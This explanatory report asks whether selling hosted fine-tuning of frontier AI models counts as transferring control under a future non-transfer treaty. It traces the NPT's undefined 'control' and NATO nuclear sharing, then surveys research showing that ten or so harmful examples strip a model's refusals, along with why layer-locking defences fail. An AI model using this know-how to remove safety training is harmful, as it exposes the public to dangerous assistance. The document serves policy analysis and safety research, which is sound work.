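# Does fine-tuning access to a frontier AI model transfer control over it?

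## What is hosted fine-tuning, and why might it amount to a transfer?

Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which a company retrains an AI model on a customer's examples, stores the retrained version on its own servers, and lets the customer use it over the internet. The customer never receives the model itself. Customers typically want a model that keeps to a house style or a fixed format. But retraining can also remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, which is why the service matters for arms control. If governments one day promise each other not to pass on dangerous AI models, someone will have to decide whether selling this service breaks that promise.

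### Weights, refusals and adapters

A large AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does with any input. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. An automated process called training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. Developing a leading model this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running the finished model to get an answer, called inference, is far cheaper and does not change the weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run inference or train the model further without asking permission. This matters most for frontier models,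 the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time.

Training on huge quantities of text produces a model that will try to help with almost anything, so developers add refusal training, which makes the model decline harmful requests. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes the usual method as supervised training on good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the model's replies guide further changes to the weights. The refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, and further training can undo them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and another company that then modifies the model to override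 that training.

Companies that run models for others usually also add protections outside the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, logs, customer checks and the power to suspend accounts. Retraining a model does not change these platform safeguards.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can change every weight, but hosts typically use a method that needs fewer computing resources, leaving the original file nearly or entirely unchanged and training a small add-on file called an adapter. The best-known such method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Weights are stored in large grids. For a grid *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (about 16.8 million numbers), LoRA keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin grids, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The tuned model then uses *W* + *BA* wherever the original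 used *W*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. An adapter is useless on its own, because it consists only of corrections to a file that somebody else holds. This is awkward for a treaty lawyer, because the customer's "own" model may be just a small file that the customer caused to exist, used together with an enormous one that never moved.

### One job from start to finish

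OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a complete fine-tuning job. It is still a good example, although OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users.

The customer first writes examples, each pairing a request with the answer they want. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 and suggests starting with 50. At this point the customer has the examples, and whoever runs the servers (the host) has the weights.

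Next the customer uploads the file and picks a base model to train. The base can be a version the customer has already fine-tuned, so changes can build up over several jobs. The host now has both the weights and the examples, though it may not keep the examples for long. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises in *Encryption of custom models* to keep none of the training data once the job ends. The host may also not be the company that built the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and does not make customers' training data available to OpenAI, so a developer may never see what a customer has trained its model to do.

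The host then trains the model, which takes minutes or hours depending on the size of the file. The sample job in OpenAI's guide went through its training file ten times, processed 1,700 tokens (fragments of words) and finished in about 15 minutes. As Hossain and colleagues point out, the provider does not repeat the expensive refusal training afterwards. It implicitly assumes that the refusals will survive training on whatever the customer has uploaded, but experiments have cast doubt on that assumption.

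When the job finishes, the host stores the tuned version and sends the customer only an identifier, a line of text beginning "ft:". Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that the customer cannot download the tuned model but has exclusive use of it and may delete it at any time, an arrangement that partly resembles ownership. Amazon also stores and manages its customers' tuned models, but lets a customer encrypt one with a key that the customer manages. If the customer withdraws the key, Amazon's service can no longer open the model.

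Finally, the customer uses the model by sending requests that include its identifier. All computation happens on the host's machines. If content filtering is on, Microsoft runs a separate service that screens requests and answers. The fine-tuned model also lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI shuts down both on the same schedule, even if the customer is still using the fine-tuned version.

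### Three ways to give someone a model

Hosted fine-tuning falls between two more familiar arrangements. In one, customers only use the model, through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. In the other, the developer gives the model's weights to a single recipient or, for an open-weight model, lets anyone download them.

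| | Ordinary use | Hosted fine-tuning | Delivery of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer receives | Answers | Answers from a private version of the model | The model file |
| Who can retrain the model | The supplier | The supplier, and the customer through the host | The supplier and the recipient |
| Whose computers run it | The host's | The host's | Any the recipient chooses |
| Can the supplier cut off use later? | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

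An ordinary user can change how a model answers by wording a request carefully, and some users talk models out of their refusals this way. But the effect lasts only while that wording is in the model's context, and the model is unchanged for other customers. A fine-tuning customer creates a version of the model that keeps behaving differently, however anyone words a request.

Policy reports differ on whether hosted fine-tuning is closer to closed or open access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models published with their training data and code. API fine-tuning comes fourth, and the report notes that people often describe everything up to that level as "closed". On this view, the important boundary is whether outsiders can download the model. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024),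 a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues instead that a fine-tuning service brings a closed model much closer in risk to an open one, because customers can remove the model's refusals without direct access to its parameters. The brief advises policymakers to spend less effort on distinguishing open models from closed ones and more on overseeing how people use both.

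*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that a model's safety training can be removed without open weights, but holds that removing it is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The claim about cost looks doubtful as a general rule, since the Stanford team spent less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The claim about irreversibility is much stronger. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what their users do, and cannot withdraw access afterwards. A company that hosts the model can still withdraw access. So the Stanford comparison seems right about what a customer can make a model say, but less persuasive about what happens once somebody notices the misuse.

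### The nuclear model

A non-transfer clause is a treaty promise not to hand a dangerous item, or control over it, to others. The standard example is Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970, and now has 191 parties. Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty defines as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

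Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices "to any recipient whatsoever". It also promises not to transfer "control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly". Separately, it promises not to "in any way" help, encourage or induce a country without nuclear weapons to make them, acquire them by other means or gain control over them.

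The ban on transfer covers every possible recipient, which would include a company, an alliance or another nuclear power. The ban on assistance applies only to helping states without nuclear weapons, but it covers a much wider range of conduct, since a state can assist without handing anything over. Article II places matching duties on non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to receive the weapons or control over them, not to make them, and "not to seek or receive any assistance" in making them.

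The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids transferring control over nuclear weapons as well as the weapons themselves. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) suggests that the drafters may have mentioned control to cover cases where it changes hands but the weapon does not move. The treaty does not define control, and governments have argued for decades about what counts, but the word leaves room for a transfer in which nothing is shipped.

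Other weapons treaties are worded more narrowly. Scher and colleagues quote the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, whose first article forbids states to transfer such weapons to any state or non-state entity and does not mention control. If that article covered "model weights" instead of "weapons", hosted fine-tuning would plainly be legal, because the weights stay with the host. With the same substitution in the nuclear wording, the answer is not obvious, because the customer has no copy but may have acquired some control. Even if control has not passed, the host is helping the customer by training a model to their specification. Whether that counts as helping them "acquire" the dangerous item depends on whether the item is the file or a model that will do as the customer asks.

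People who draft AI agreements have been borrowing from the nuclear regime for some time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds a category of literature that uses it as a model for new institutions and agreements, alongside precedents from aviation, climate science and finance. Most of these proposals regulate things that a government could count or lock up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would keep the most advanced AI chips from states that haven't joined. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies non-proliferation to chips, research ideas and model weights. A hosted fine-tuning customer receives neither chips nor weights, so a rule that covered only those could fail to cover the service.

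Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, have drafted a full treaty. They cite Article I of the nuclear treaty as the precedent for their own first article, which goes further. Parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from developing it. Their definition of a training run expressly includes fine-tuning. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. No AI treaty with a non-transfer clause is in force, so the argument over hosted fine-tuning is about how to write a future clause.

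The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, which makes the drafting harder. Whoever controls a warhead decides whether it goes off, and a foreign government cannot change what it does by sending data to its owner. With a fine-tuned model, the customer can change how the model responds to a dangerous request by sending the host ten training examples, while the host decides whether the model runs at all. Effective control, meaning the practical power to decide what a model does regardless of who owns or stores it, may then belong to the customer, to the host, or partly to each.

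Does a customer who retrains a model on someone else's servers gain effective control of it, even though the host can still read the requests and switch the model off? The permission and practical ability to change a model's behaviour by further training is called the modification right. Should a non-transfer clause follow possession of the weights, the modification right, or both?

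## What does "control" mean in the nuclear non-transfer clause?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines neither "transfer" nor "control". The negotiators knowingly left "control" undefined. In March 1966 the United States proposed a one-sentence definition, which the Soviet Union attacked. The two countries disagreed about what a country must be able to do with a weapon to count as controlling it, and the text they presented in August 1967 did not define the word.

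### American weapons in Europe

The quarrel was largely about West Germany. The United States began moving nuclear weapons to Europe in September 1954 because Soviet conventional forces there were much stronger than those of NATO, the Western military alliance. By 1960 it had thousands in place. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes a system in which the United States kept custody of the warheads, while allied forces could own the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Nobody could arm these until the American president released the warheads, which would then come under NATO command.

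In December 1960 Washington proposed going further, with a "multilateral force" of nuclear-armed vessels, eventually with crews from several NATO countries. The president would still have had to approve any launch. According to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, coded switches called permissive action links would have enforced this requirement. Moscow doubted that it would last. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would first get majority voting to replace unanimous decisions and so "eliminate the US veto". Much of the later argument over the word "control" was about whether an American veto was enough.

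### The drafts of 1965 and 1966

The main negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) reprints the successive drafts. The first American draft, of 17 August 1965, would have stopped nuclear states from transferring weapons "into the national control" of a non-nuclear state, directly or through a military alliance. It would also have barred any other action that raised the number of states and organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". The word "independent" left room for the multilateral force, because a West German sailor on a NATO ship had no independent power if the United States could refuse to fire.

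The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 was much stricter. It barred nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons to the ownership or control of non-nuclear states or groups of them, and from giving them "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use" of such weapons. It also barred giving the weapons, or control over their "emplacement and use", to a non-nuclear state's troops, even if those troops served under an alliance's command. Finally, it prohibited passing on information that could help a country use nuclear weapons, which would have complicated the training of allied pilots.

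American officials noticed that the Soviet language might prohibit NATO's existing arrangements. Alberque quotes Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff, who wrote in October 1965 that he would read it that way without a clear understanding to the contrary. Keeny also saw a possible bargain, roughly the one reached a year later, in which Moscow would give up that language if Washington gave up the multilateral force.

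In January 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson asking what NATO was planning. In his reply, which Alberque dates to about 23 January, Johnson defined proliferation as a non-nuclear nation building up its own nuclear capability, or becoming entitled or able to fire nuclear weapons without the "explicit concurrent decision" of a nation that already had them. He added that he would not sign anything that stopped allies from taking part in their own defence by means that fell short of proliferation.

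The American amendments of 21 March 1966 wrote that formula into the draft treaty with small changes. Article IV(c) defined control as the "right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision" of a state that already had such weapons. The amendments dropped the word "explicit" and turned Johnson's definition of proliferation into a definition of control. Article I now banned transfers into the control of a non-nuclear state or an association of such states, but under this definition a transfer counted only if the recipient could fire the weapons without a nuclear state's agreement.

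### How the definition disappeared

On 28 April 1966, the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, objected that "control" had a much broader meaning in English than the American definition gave it, in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Meeting* (1966). American delegates had themselves used the broader meaning in 1946 and 1947, when they told a UN commission that control of atomic weapons covered their production, ownership, handling and disposal. Roshchin argued that under the new definition, West Germany could receive nuclear weapons, store them, transport them as it liked, load them into its own aircraft and fly with them, and would need American consent only to use them.

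Roshchin also used the veto to argue against the draft. If the draft really prevented weapons from changing hands, he asked in effect, why would it need a rule about who could veto their use? He had a point about the wording, since handing over a securely locked warhead would not have given the recipient "control" as Article IV(c) defined it. But the definition was somewhat stricter than he made it sound, because it covered the *ability* to fire as well as the right. A country holding an unlocked warhead would have had control of it regardless of what it had promised Washington.

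The two sides settled the matter in private, mostly at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York in the autumn of 1966. The Soviet negotiators dropped their language on participation, access, training and emplacement. The Americans gave up the multilateral force and accepted a ban on transfers to any recipient, including alliances. Roland Timerbaev, who was on the Soviet team, writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Americans explained that "control" still meant the right or ability to use the weapons without a nuclear power's agreement. By his account, the Soviet side did not oppose this but told them that control also included possession. The negotiators never formally defined the term, either in these talks or in Geneva. The identical drafts that the two countries submitted on 24 August 1967 contained today's Article I, without a definition of control.

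The United States had already given the Soviet delegation its own interpretation of the treaty, in a set of questions and answers, on 28 April 1967. It said that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the aircraft or missiles that carried them, so allies could own those aircraft and missiles and train on them. It also said that the treaty did not deal with joint planning or with American weapons on allied soil. The Soviets replied that they would not be bound by unilateral interpretations, and William Foster, the chief American negotiator, answered that he was not asking them to be.

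### Three tests

Three different ideas of control run through these papers. The negotiators did not name them, but it helps to have names.

Under a possession test, control passes when the recipient physically holds the weapon and can store, move or load it. Roshchin thought this was the main thing missing from the American definition. Under a concurrent-decision test, control passes when the recipient can use the weapon without a new decision by the supplier, as in the American amendments. Under a participation test, control passes when the recipient shares in decisions about the weapon, even if others can outvote or overrule it. The Soviet draft of 1965 used roughly this test.

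Each test can be met without the others, so they are not simply three degrees of strictness. A country could guard a warhead that it had no code to arm. It could sit on a targeting committee without seeing a warhead. In principle, it could hold the launch code for a missile on someone else's ship, and so be able to fire a weapon it did not possess. This last case is relevant to a customer who retrains an AI model without receiving the weights.

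NATO's current nuclear sharing arrangement is a good test case for them. As Hood describes it, the United States stations nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey and keeps custody of them in peacetime. Military personnel from the host countries train to handle and use the weapons. The Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of every NATO member except France, develops nuclear policy. In a war, the United States could authorise allied crews to use the weapons.

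| Does control pass to the ally when... | Possession test | Concurrent-decision test | Participation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons sit on its soil under US custody? | No | No | Only if it gets a say in their use |
| its crews train to use them? | Only if they hold real weapons | No, if the US can still prevent use | Arguably |
| it joins in nuclear planning? | No | No | Yes |
| its crews receive the weapons in wartime? | Yes | Disputable | Yes |

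The wartime entry under the concurrent-decision test is disputable because "concurrent" is unclear. An allied pilot cannot take off with an American bomb until the president has released it, but once in the air with the bomb armed, the pilot can drop it without another American decision. The United States has kept control if the president's earlier approval counts as concurrent, but not if approval has to come at the moment of use or if the United States must still be able to withdraw it.

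In its 1967 answers, the United States got round this without relying on the president's approval. It said that stationing the weapons did not transfer them or control over them before a decision to go to war, and that the treaty would stop applying once that decision was made. This looks like a tacit admission that handing the weapons to allied crews would be a transfer if the treaty were still in force.

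### The dispute over nuclear sharing

Critics of nuclear sharing argue that moving weapons to a non-nuclear country and training its forces to use them is a transfer, that a seat in nuclear planning gives that country some control, and that releasing the weapons to it in war would give it much more. Hood traces these complaints through the treaty's review conferences, held every five years. In 1985 Sri Lanka argued that stationing the weapons was enough to break Article I, and Peru pointed out that some nuclear states had openly said they intended to hand over control in a war. In 1995 the Philippines asked the Netherlands whether it was a nuclear or a non-nuclear state. By 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states outside the Cold War blocs, was calling nuclear sharing a clear violation.

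NATO replies that a transfer requires both the physical presence of the weapons in another country and the passing of control. In peacetime the weapons remain under US custody and control, so the second condition is not met. The United States holds that the treaty does not deal with training and planning, and that it no longer applies in war.

NATO's historical argument is stronger than its critics usually allow. Alberque, who was a NATO official when he wrote his study, argues that the two superpowers worded Articles I and II so that nuclear sharing could continue. He reports that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the Americans in 1966 that the text should not ban consultation among allies. Soviet delegates received the American answers in April 1967 and did not dispute them in the Geneva debates. Alberque's position at NATO may have biased his account, but Timerbaev, who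 was on the Soviet side of the negotiations, supports part of it. Although he considered weapons stationed abroad a relic of the Cold War, he wrote that the treaty did not forbid them.

The weakness is that an interpretation shared by two countries may not settle the meaning of a treaty open to every country. The US government showed its interpretation to its allies and the Soviet Union, and according to Shaker to other "key delegations", but Hood found no sign that the full committee in Geneva ever discussed it. The US government made it public on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat later confirmed that Sweden had signed without knowing of it.

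Russia has since argued both sides. In 2015 its delegate called NATO's nuclear sharing "a blatant violation" of Articles I and II, and Russia repeated the charge at the review conference of August 2022. Seven months later, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would place tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had already removed a ban on nuclear weapons from its constitution. Russian instructors began training Belarusian personnel in April 2023, the first warheads arrived by June, and the Belarusian president declared the deliveries complete in December. Neither government has published a detailed legal defence. Putin argued that the Americans had been doing the same for decades, so Russia could do it too "without violating our obligations". This contradicts Russia's earlier accusation against NATO, at least for stationing and training, so either the accusation was wrong or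 Russia's deployment in Belarus was also a breach.

### What can the text settle?

Hood, a lawyer at the University of Auckland, applied the standard rules of treaty interpretation to four practices: stationing, training, joint decision-making and wartime transfer. Under these rules, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may turn to the negotiating record. Later agreements and consistent practice among the parties also count.

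She could not decide from the wording alone whether the clause covers the first three practices. One dictionary meaning of "transfer", to convey something from one place to another, would cover stationing, but another, to hand over possession or control, would not. "Control" can mean having power over something or exercising a "restraining or directing influence" on it. An ally that argues against a strike in a planning meeting may have a restraining influence, but it hardly has power over the bomb. The treaty's purpose, to prevent proliferation, does not settle the question, since the two sides also disagree about whether proliferation happens when a country gets a little influence or only when it gets complete control.

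The negotiating record is divided in the same way. Hood sorts the early positions into three groups. NATO members wanted to ban only an independent ability to fire nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union opposed shared ownership and control but would accept stationing under a nuclear power's command. Many non-aligned states, and some Soviet allies, wanted to ban any movement of weapons to non-nuclear countries. In July 1966 the Mexican delegate observed that neither superpower's draft seemed to forbid stationing as long as the owner kept "control", and that "the whole of the discussion turns on this term". The final text did not end the confusion. Within weeks, Czechoslovakia praised it for having no loopholes, while India complained that it failed to deal with stationing or training.

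Later practice is NATO's best evidence, but it isn't enough to establish NATO's position. The first review conference declared by consensus in 1975 that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II, when both superpowers openly kept weapons in other countries. But Yugoslavia stated for the record that the document did not reflect the debate, and the 1985 conference only "acknowledged" the parties' own declarations that they had complied. Hood concludes that no agreement on stationing, training or joint planning has emerged in the 57 years since the treaty was signed.

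She finds a clear answer only on wartime transfer, and it goes against NATO. Nothing in the treaty suspends it in war. Article X lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but the party must give three months' notice. That requirement would make little sense if the obligations lapsed automatically when war began. The 1985 conference also agreed by consensus that observing Articles I and II was central to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances".

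Alberque reports that in September 1966 the American and Soviet ministers agreed that the treaty would not govern control of nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". This seems to count against Hood's reading, but under the rules she applies, an understanding between two negotiators counts only if the others knew of it and shared it. Her reading seems stronger in law, but it has not changed NATO's plans, which still provide for allied crews to use the weapons in a conflict.

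Hood writes that she had always read Articles I and II as prohibiting nuclear sharing and did not expect to find them ambiguous. She now advises opponents of sharing to rely instead on Article VI, which obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. She argues that states making steady progress towards disarmament would have had to start giving up nuclear sharing long ago.

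### The cost of leaving it vague

The vagueness was meant to let both sides sign. Hood describes American drafters looking for wording that might satisfy Moscow while leaving room for NATO's arrangements, and insisting on either side's definition could well have prevented a treaty. Selezneva calls the result "an agreement to disagree". A new non-transfer clause that leaves "control" undefined may also get signed and then stay in dispute for more than half a century, with each government applying the test that permits what it already does.

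Writing "effective control" instead would not fix this, because the phrase has a separate meaning in the law of state responsibility. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had effective control of rebel operations in Nicaragua, to decide whether the rebels' unlawful acts counted as acts of the United States. That test was not designed to determine when a weapon, or a model, has passed into someone else's control.

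The American definition of 1966 was at least specific enough for Roshchin to work out what it would permit and object before anyone had signed. But it left open whether the supplier could approve once in advance or had to decide each time, and a drafter who borrowed it today would have to choose.

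## How little fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, and what remains?

The American definition of 1966 depended on what a recipient could do without a further decision by the supplier. A fine-tuning customer needs the host to accept a training job, and may then have a model that answers requests the original refused. In 2023, researchers produced such a model with ten training examples. Later experiments on newer and larger models have mostly confirmed that a small training job is enough and that the model keeps most of its knowledge. They have also shown that a model can stop refusing and still give little real help.

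### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tried to remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and from Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the training data, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5.

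Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the top score for harmfulness. After five passes of fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, 88.8% did. This job cost less than $0.20, the price cited in the Stanford brief. Llama-2 reached 50% with ten examples and 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example job updated Llama-2's weights only five times, whereas developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train models to refuse.

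*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning also removed most of the refusals from GPT-4, the most capable model of the time. Working with OpenAI, the researchers trained it on 340 harmful examples and gave it 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. A person judged whether each answer contained useful harmful information. The share that did rose from 6.8% (4 answers) to 94.9% (56 answers). The researchers put the total cost at under $245, including about $63 for training, but this was an estimate because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public.

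Fine-tuning removed nearly all of GPT-4's refusals on this test but reduced its general ability very little. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it fell from 85.1% to 82.1%, and on school mathematics from 37% to 35%.

Fine-tuning did not remove every refusal, however. When the researchers asked about weapons, which the training examples had not prepared the model for, it tended to refuse at first, but it complied after some further prompting that had no effect on the original GPT-4.

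Qi and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained both models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Harmful answers still became more common.

| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% | Qi and colleagues |
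| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | 6.8% | 94.9% | Zhan and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |

The GPT-4 row is not strictly comparable with the others because the two teams used different requests and judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo has two starting rates because Qi and colleagues gave it different standing instructions in the two tests.

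### Later tests on more models

Refusals were no harder to remove from larger open-weight models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work by Simon Lermen and colleagues, who spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times the size of the one Qi's team used. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning were also vulnerable.

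In *TamperBench*, the widest survey, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and method, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Tampering could push all 21 models above 0.74 on a scale of harmful answering from 0 to 1, including five that other researchers had hardened against attack.

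This result is a deliberate worst case, the best of many attempts by someone who holds the weights. Customers of a hosted service can usually change fewer settings. In 2023 OpenAI's service let Qi and colleagues choose only the number of passes through the data, but that was still enough to remove the model's refusals.

### Harmless data and unsteady results

If ordinary data can weaken refusals, a customer might do it by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how reliably this happens. They tuned two small open-weight models, from Meta and Mistral, on Alpaca and Dolly, a similar public collection. They ran each job five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. Then they gave each model 440 unsafe instructions and counted how many it carried out.

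Fine-tuning made the model substantially less safe with every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the effect varied with the random seed alone. In the most extreme case, the Meta model carried out either 73% or 82% of the instructions after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed. Testing the same model twice could also give different results, because a model's output is partly random. When asked for racist abuse, one tuned model rebuked the user on one try and wrote the abuse on another.

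Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the data or the training process caused the drop in safety. They had the Meta model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. Safety fell much less than with the human-written answers, which suggests that the new content or format causes most of the drop.

By contrast, when they tuned a hosted model, GPT-4o-mini, on the same data through OpenAI's service, it became safer on average than the original. This may reflect OpenAI's safeguards more than any robustness in the model, because the job log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the model became available. A few of the tuned model's answers to hate-speech requests were still more toxic than anything the original had produced.

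A follow-up from the same institute, Canada's National Research Council, casts some doubt on the general claim about harmless data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions, for as long as a practitioner plausibly would. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, both larger models were about as safe as when they started, and one of the smaller models was safer.

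They also found that the safety measurement could be badly wrong. Models trained to answer with a single letter did so even for dangerous requests, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. After training on mathematics, one model looked safer or less safe than the original depending on the set of requests used to test it.

The type of data probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction datasets such as Alpaca caused most of this increase, while training on mathematics or medical exam questions usually had little effect.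 Llama-3.1-8B gave advice on robbing a bank after 200 small training steps on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics.

Chance also affected these results, with versions that differed only in their random seed typically 5 points apart, and in one case 26. A single published figure for how far fine-tuning weakens a model is therefore only a rough guide, and a host that finds a customer's model has lost its refusals cannot infer that the customer wanted this.

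### Why a small job is enough

A model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and the opening usually determines whether it will refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how likely five models were to open with a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Fine-tuning that changes the first few words can therefore change the rest of the answer without teaching the model anything about the subject.

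The tuned model might have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still tell them apart but no longer refuse the harmful ones. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause. A refusal rate cannot show which explanation is right, so Cao and colleagues examined the models' internals.

A model processes text in fragments, passing each one through a stack of layers that each produce a long list of numbers. Cao and colleagues built probes, simple formulas that use those numbers to predict whether a request is harmful. They fitted the probes to the original models and applied them unchanged to all 138 tuned versions. Using the numbers from the last fragment of each request, the probes classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including a Mistral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

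The difference appeared slightly later, at the last position before the answer begins. There, the probe typically missed 39% of the harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The internal numbers for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones, and the further they drifted, the more often the model complied. The information that a request was harmful was still present, but it had less effect where the answer starts. A probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it, so this is good evidence that the model had not forgotten which requests are harmful, but weaker evidence for any particular account of how refusal works.

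Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found something similar after deliberately harmful training on six open-weight models. The base versions of three of these models, which had no safety training, separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as the safety-trained versions, so the models seem to learn this distinction in their original training on text. Safety training appears to have taught them to refuse requests they could already recognize as harmful, and that refusal is easier to remove than the ability to recognize them.

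Lee and colleagues tried to find the part of the model that produces refusals, so that a developer could protect it. They ran the original and the damaged model side by side and copied the original's internal numbers into the damaged one, one layer at a time. This did little at shallow layers, but past a certain depth, which varied between models, refusals came back abruptly.

They then locked every layer up to that depth and repeated the harmful training on the remaining layers. After training on 100 harmful examples, all six models refused at most 3% of harmful requests, compared with more than 90% originally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the damage had moved to later layers. Copying now restored refusals at layers 27 and 28, above the locked layers, instead of at layer 15.

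Locking helped when there was very little harmful data. On the Llama model, it worked with ten harmful examples but had failed by twenty-five. Lee and colleagues conclude that locking could protect a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but could not stop one who chooses how much harmful data to include.

### How dangerous ability grows with size

If refusal is only a habit laid over a model's knowledge, removing it should reveal more in a larger model, which knows more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They tuned the models on 51 harmful examples and measured how often the models complied with dangerous requests about biology. Separately, they measured how well the models answered multiple-choice questions about related science, which are harmless enough that models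 rarely refuse them.

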